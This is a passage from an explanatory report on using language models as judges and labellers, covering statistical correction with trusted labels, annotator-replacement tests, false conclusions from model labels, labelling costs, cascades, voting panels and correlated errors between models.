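When each system has fresh trusted labels, PPI++ is the safer choice. In the biology comparison, it was the only method that put Gemma ahead, with an estimated lead of 14.9 points. Its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 just missed the true lead of 4.8, probably because the judge was so poor on Gemma's answers that the estimate depended almost entirely on the small trusted sample.

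### How many trusted labels a judge can save

PPI++ roughly halved the variance for System A, which is the same gain as doubling the number of trusted labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how large this gain can ever be. They proved that, with unlimited cheap labels, the best possible gain depends only on the correlation between the judge's labels and the trusted ones:

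effective number of trusted labels = actual number / (1 − correlation²)

The share of trusted labels that a judge can make unnecessary is the square of its correlation with them. That share is a quarter at a correlation of 0.5 and about half at 0.7.

Their main theorem then shows that the squared correlation is at most 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. The conditions are:

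- Every label is one of two values, such as right or wrong.
- The trusted labels are a random sample.
- The method of correction is right on average and uses only the labels, not the content of the questions.
- The judge labels at least half of the answers correctly, but no larger a share than the evaluated system gets right.

If a system gets 85% of questions right and a judge grades 80% of its answers correctly, the judge can at best make 500 trusted labels equivalent to 1,000. Correction by sensitivity and specificity gains nothing in this case. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for this correction to beat trusted labels alone. For a random sample, it amounts to a squared correlation above 0.5 between the judge's labels and the trusted ones. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition; Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even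 GPT-4.1 mini met it.

A judge's errors matter most when it grades systems better than itself. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other systems by comparing their answers with its own. One system gets the same 80 right plus five more, and another gets those 80 plus 15 more. The judge is wrong on each of the extra questions, so it marks the correct answers as mistakes. The system with 85 right answers loses five points and scores 95, while the one with 95 loses 15 and scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely in cases like this. Real models' answers overlap less perfectly, but the order of the ten best models still changed a great deal when the answer key came from Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the exam questions of MMLU.

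The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gain. On MMLU, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the best models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often much lower. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. In the case of System A, even a fairly good judge only just doubles the value of the trusted labels, although it labels 86% of A's answers correctly and A gets only 60% right.

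The number of trusted labels a small judge can save depends on whether it sees the right answer. When two annotators use both labels equally often, kappa equals the correlation, so we can square the kappas that Norman and colleagues measured on JudgeBench to estimate how many trusted labels each judge could save on questions that hard. Qwen3 8B would save about 8% and GPT-5.4 mini about 14%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.4 and 77% for Claude Opus 4.6. With the correct answer in its prompt, as in Laddha and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 8B would save about half. A cheap judge without a reference answer is therefore hardly worth correcting on difficult questions, because the researcher would need nearly as many trusted labels as with no judge at all.

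Dorner and colleagues suggest that the limit may be exceeded when judging is much easier than answering, as it is when the judge has a reference answer, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the maximum gain rises from two to four. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts also helps somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, this raised the gain slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

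### Testing whether a model can replace a person

All these corrections treat the trusted labels as the truth. On many tasks people disagree, and then a researcher may want to know whether the model is at least as good as another human annotator would be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for this. It needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items:

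1. Set one person aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Test statistically whether the model does at least as well as the person, after allowing it a small handicap.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The share of people that the model beats is its winning rate. It passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

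The handicap reflects the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that on 100 items the model agrees better with the other annotators on 15, the person does on 22, and they tie on 63. The person leads by seven points. The model passes with a handicap of 0.2 but not with 0.1, because it is still quite possible that the person's true lead is more than ten points. A model can therefore pass against experts even when it is noticeably worse than they are.

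The table gives the winning rates of six models from 2024, without examples in the prompt. The two open models could not read images.

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 (small version) | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
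| Better of two conversations (MT-Bench) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Framing of climate articles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Quality of prompts | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
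| Features of skin lesions | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 | – | – |

GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini each passed the test on six of the ten tasks, though not the same six. Llama passed on three of eight and Mistral on one of eight, all about sentiment or framing. The task made at least as much difference as the model. On SummEval, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's average winning rate from 0 to 0.77 on samples of 100 items. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models worse in 45% of cases.

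A pass means the model is about as good as one of these annotators, who may not be very good. On the word-relation task, pairs of annotators gave the same label only 33% of the time, and GPT-4o passed with labels that matched the majority label on 38% of items. It may be a reasonable replacement for a crowd worker on that task, but its labels can't be assumed to be correct.

The original test works best when the same people label every item, which large projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require this. It takes several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the labels falls. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

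### Wrong conclusions from model labels

A model can pass such a test and still lead a researcher to a false conclusion, because its few errors may all fall on one side of a comparison, as System B's did. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in social science. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 data sets, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human labels and the models' labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

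Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. They then averaged the error rate on hypotheses with no real difference and the rate on those with one. This average was 31% for the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, and 50% for models with 1 billion.

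A researcher who looked at no data and always concluded that there was no difference would also score 50%, because they would make no false findings but miss every real one. By this measure, the labels from the smallest models were useless for testing hypotheses.

Error rates were well above 31%, approaching 70%, for hypotheses close to the usual threshold of significance, where changing a few labels can make a significant result insignificant. Many of those "wrong" conclusions would also change with a new sample of texts. On the other hand, the team removed items on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the labelling easier than in practice. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

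Choosing a more accurate model reduced the risk less than one might expect. The task explained 21% of the variation in risk that the team could account for, the model's labelling performance explained 8%, and the wording of the prompt explained less than 1%. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology and framing. Even when a model's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% to 77% on average.

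Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. People labelled either a random sample or the items on which the model seemed least reliable, which a researcher might also send to a larger model. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the team found a difference in about 10% of the tests where none existed, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. This comparison makes the human labels look better than they are, because a sample of 100 is too small to find many differences, real or false.

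Statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference reduced false findings to about the intended 5%, but they raised the share of real differences missed by as much as 60 percentage points. This happens because an accurate margin of error is wide enough to hide a modest difference, as the example with two systems shows. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was still about 20%.

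The same freedom to choose a model and a prompt makes deliberate cheating easy. By picking among the 18 models and a few prompt wordings, the team could produce a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences. They recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

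## When is the larger model worth its price?

A larger model is worth paying for when the errors it prevents would cost more than the difference in price. That difference is often about a cent per label or less, so the most accurate model is usually the sensible choice for a few thousand labels. For hundreds of thousands of labels, it can make sense to use the larger model for only part of the work.

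### What a label costs

cost per label = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + cost of checking / number of labels

Suppose a project needs 100,000 labels and each prompt has 1,000 tokens. The table uses the input prices that Norman and colleagues list for April 2026. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, so the table uses an output price of five times the input price.

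| Model | Input price per million tokens | 100,000 labels, ten-token verdicts | 100,000 labels, 2,000 tokens of reasoning each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $16 | $165 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $79 | $825 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $263 | $2,750 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $525 | $5,500 |

Reasoning raises the cost about tenfold, so GPT-5.4 mini with long reasoning costs more than Claude Opus 4.6 with short verdicts. Laddha and colleagues estimate that short verdicts give a nearly 800-fold saving, but they leave out the cost of the prompt and assume that a reasoning judge uses all 8,192 tokens. With the prompt and prices assumed here, the saving would be at most 40-fold.

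More recent fees cover an even wider range. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured them on 120 judgments. At those rates, 100,000 labels would cost $1,218 with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, $39 with GPT-4.1 mini and $4.40 with Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text.

Checking a model's labels can cost more than producing them. If a person takes two minutes per item and earns $30 an hour, 300 trusted labels cost $300, which is more than the cost of all 100,000 short verdicts from GPT-5.4.

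These figures show how much an error has to cost before the larger model pays for itself. For short verdicts, GPT-5.4 costs about 0.18 cents more per label than GPT-5.4 mini. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 was right on 81.2% of pairs and GPT-5.4 mini on 69.6%, so the larger model is worth its price on questions that hard if an error costs more than about 1.6 cents. GPT-6 costs about 1.2 cents more per label than Jev but was only 1.7 points more accurate over 4,850 judgments on public benchmarks, so an error would have to cost more than about 71 cents to justify using GPT-6 on those tasks.

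With a better judge, a researcher also needs fewer trusted labels to correct the judge's scores. On questions as hard as JudgeBench's, a researcher would need about 860 trusted labels with GPT-5.4 mini, or 630 with GPT-5.4, to match the precision of 1,000 trusted labels alone. At $1 per label, using GPT-5.4 would save $230 on labels, which is more than the extra $184 it costs for 100,000 verdicts.

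### Price is a poor guide to quality

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges. Four input prices were each shared by exactly two of them, and in each pair the newer judge had a much higher kappa on JudgeBench.

| Input price per million tokens | Older judge | Kappa | Newer judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 0.325 | GPT-oss 120B (August 2025) | 0.687 |
| $2.00 | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0.487 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 0.841 |
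| $2.50 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.309 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.606 |
| $3.00 | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0.633 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.782 |

Across all 21 judges, the rank correlation between input price and kappa is about 0.38. Input price leaves out the cost of reasoning, and reasoning may have helped GPT-oss 120B. If that model wrote 1,000 tokens per verdict, it would cost about six times as much as its input price suggests, but still less than GPT-5.4 with a short verdict.

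The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year, on problems from a mathematics contest, to 1,000-fold at some performance levels. At the 13-fold rate, labels that cost $2,750 today would cost about $210 in a year. But only people who switch models get the saving, and they have to check the labels again because a new model can be stricter or more lenient than the old one.

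### Sending only the hard items to the larger model

In a cascade, the cheap model labels every item, and the larger model relabels the items the cheap model was least confident about.

cost per label = cheap model's cost + share escalated × larger model's cost

If the cheap model costs a third as much as the larger one, the cascade saves money only if it escalates fewer than two thirds of the items. Jev costs 0.36% as much as GPT-6, so a cascade from Jev to GPT-6 would save money unless it escalated nearly every item.

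A cascade works only if the cheap model's confidence predicts its errors. Suppose the cheap model mislabels 20 items in 100, the larger model mislabels 8, and the researcher sends the 30 items with the lowest confidence to the larger model. If confidence is unrelated to error, those 30 items contain about six of the cheap model's mistakes. The other 14 remain, the larger model mislabels two or three of the 30, and accuracy is about 84%. If confidence predicts error and the 30 items contain 16 of the mistakes, only four remain. Even if the larger model mislabels six of these harder items, accuracy is 90% at the same cost.

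The usual measure of how well confidence identifies wrong labels is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a study of cascades in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, uses a stricter test, in which low confidence should identify items that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right. Escalating an item that both get wrong costs money without improving the label.

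Small models can fail even the easier test. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that the probability Mistral 7B assigned to its preferred chatbot answer had an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. They got a better measure by prompting the judge five times, with different examples of human preferences each time, and averaging the probabilities. This raised the AUROC to 0.63 for Mistral and from 0.64 to 0.72 for GPT-4.

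One cascade started with Mistral 7B, moved up to GPT-3.5 and ended with GPT-4. Each model's confidence threshold was set using 500 human labels so that, with 90% probability, the accepted verdicts would agree with people at a chosen rate. With that rate set at 80% on Chatbot Arena, the cascade reached 80.2% agreement at 21.5% of GPT-4's cost, while GPT-4 alone reached 77.8%. A cascade without GPT-4 reached 80.3% at 12.6% of GPT-4's cost.

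These savings are smaller than they look, because the first cascade left 22% of the items unlabelled and the second left 32%. In a related test, people disagreed more on the skipped items. To match GPT-4 over the whole set, someone would have to label the first cascade's skipped items with about 70% agreement. The low costs also depend on prompting each judge only once. With five prompts and an 85% target, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item, and it labelled 63% of items, compared with 61% for a single prompt.

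### Newer cascades

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested cascades that label every item. Li and colleagues escalated from Jev to GPT-6. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) escalated from either Jev or pplx-decider, a similar decision model, to Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning.

| Larger judge | Test | Escalated (%) | Cascade's accuracy compared with the larger judge's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
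| GPT-6 Astra | RewardBench and JudgeBench | 31 | +0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Two new sets of questions with right answers | 74 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LLMBar | 10 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LLMBar | 17 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | JudgeBench | 41 | −2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | JudgeBench | 60 | −2.1 |

The first cascade cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, although the formula predicts about 32% when 31% of items are escalated. The cost was presumably higher because the cascade escalates hard pairs, and a reasoning model generates more text on those. On the two new sets, where Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, cascading saved only a quarter of the cost.

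GPT-6 was also an expensive baseline. On the 4,850 public judgments, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 and cost half as much. Switching to GPT-5.6 Sol would have helped about as much as building the cascade, though the two comparisons use different items.

Most cheap judges do badly as the first stage of a cascade. Li and colleagues tried eight, including some open models, and only Jev's cascade stayed within two points of GPT-6 on both RewardBench and JudgeBench while saving at least 30% on each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of decision models, describes a cascade whose first judge was so close to chance that it had to escalate 92% to 100% of items, which cancelled the saving. Subramanian found AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90 for Jev and pplx-decider, and 0.63 to 0.81 for Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter decision model.

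The smaller model's confident mistakes never reach the larger model. Jev's AUROC was 0.84 when the two answers were similar in style and 0.76 when the wrong one was more elaborate. Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on about 100 trusted labels from the task and allowing for the margin of error in that sample. In their simulations, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

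Cascades are better at saving money than at raising accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cascades matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on seven test sets. Their largest gain over the best single judge was 3.7 points, on a set where that judge was weak.

### Panels of small models

A panel takes a majority vote among several models. It removes many of the errors that judges make independently, but judges tend to be wrong about the same items, and then extra votes add little:

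independent votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1 divided by the correlation, which is two votes here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The formula gives

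9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member, Qwen3 32B, was right on 71.8%. On two similar data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires trusted labels. But anyone with enough trusted labels to identify it has little reason to pay for the other eight judges.

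The best of Laddha and colleagues' ten three-judge panels needed three times as many model runs as Phi-4 alone but was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate, a gain of about 39 correct verdicts in 64,824. Letting the judges debate was worse. No debating group beat its strongest member, perhaps because a judge that was right can switch to another judge's confident wrong verdict.

Fu and Liu tested a vote across languages, and it too did little better than its best member, Qwen2.5 72B. Averaged over their five tasks, the vote had a kappa of 0.29 on correct-or-incorrect verdicts, against 0.27 for Qwen alone. On grades from 1 to 5, Qwen was slightly ahead, with 0.21 against 0.20 for the vote. Voting mainly protects people who can't test the judges first from relying on a poor one.

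### Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

If better models made more varied mistakes, panels would become more useful as models improved. The evidence points the other way.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed more often. Even after allowing for that, pairs of more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistake.

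Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared only models from different developers, and their measure corrects for the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance. They also found that models used as judges overrate models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

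Some of this similarity may come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Such items make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve. Neither study rules this out, though Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

Among newer judges too, a panel of larger models was much more accurate than a panel of small ones, even though its errors were more correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on 400 RewardBench pairs. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.20, so their votes were equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. But the larger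 models' combined vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 70.5% for the small models.

Hossain and colleagues suggest mixing large and small judges because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. The correlation is low partly because it can't exceed about 0.5 when one judge is wrong on 11% of items and the other on 34%. Adding the five small judges to six large ones raised accuracy on RewardBench from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the panel of three large models. On a safety benchmark, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%, but the three large models averaged 71% individually. Small judges may add some independent evidence, but a single strong judge is about as accurate and much simpler to use.

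### Choosing for the task

When a reference answer is available, a small model that gives a short verdict is usually enough. If there is no reference but the question has one right answer, it may be worth paying for a larger model to write one. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a single reference for each question and gave it to the cheap judges. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 91.4% for Jev and from 66.6% to 88.0% for Kev-4B. With one reference shared across 16 answers, 100,000 labels from Jev would cost about $32, compared with $517 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and Jev picked a correct answer about as often. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, references lowered accuracy for the four decision models that were strongest without one, including Jev (from 81.7% to 75.4%), and raised it for the other ten, including Kev-4B (from 57.3% to 68.5%).

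The larger model is easier to justify when the systems being compared differ only slightly, because even errors that fall equally on both systems shrink the measured gap. A judge that shrinks the gap to 40% of its true size needs about four times as many items to detect it as one that shrinks it to 80%. A cheaper judge could still cost less overall, but only if its errors fall equally on both systems, and checking that requires trusted labels for each system. Using a panel of judges can produce spurious differences if the researcher counts each vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that this produced a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper test found none.

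In a low-resource language, paying for a larger model gives little assurance of better labels. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) found that cascades helped more on some tasks than on others. Escalating Jev's uncertain answers to a GPT model raised accuracy on multilingual exam questions from 89.6% to 92.7%, while escalating the same number at random gave 90.2%. The best gains were only 0.4 points on comparing answers and 0.7 points on rating summaries. There is no good way to tell whether the larger model is better in a given low-resource language until a native speaker has labelled a sample, so that labelling should be paid for first.

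If errors are expensive, the larger model is cheap by comparison, but its labels still need checking, and agreement among several models is not a substitute for that check. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, that verdict was wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. At $1 per trusted label, having a person review the 5,000 least certain of 100,000 labels would cost $5,000, about as much as running Claude Opus 4.6 with long reasoning on all 100,000 items. A person may also catch mistakes that the models share.
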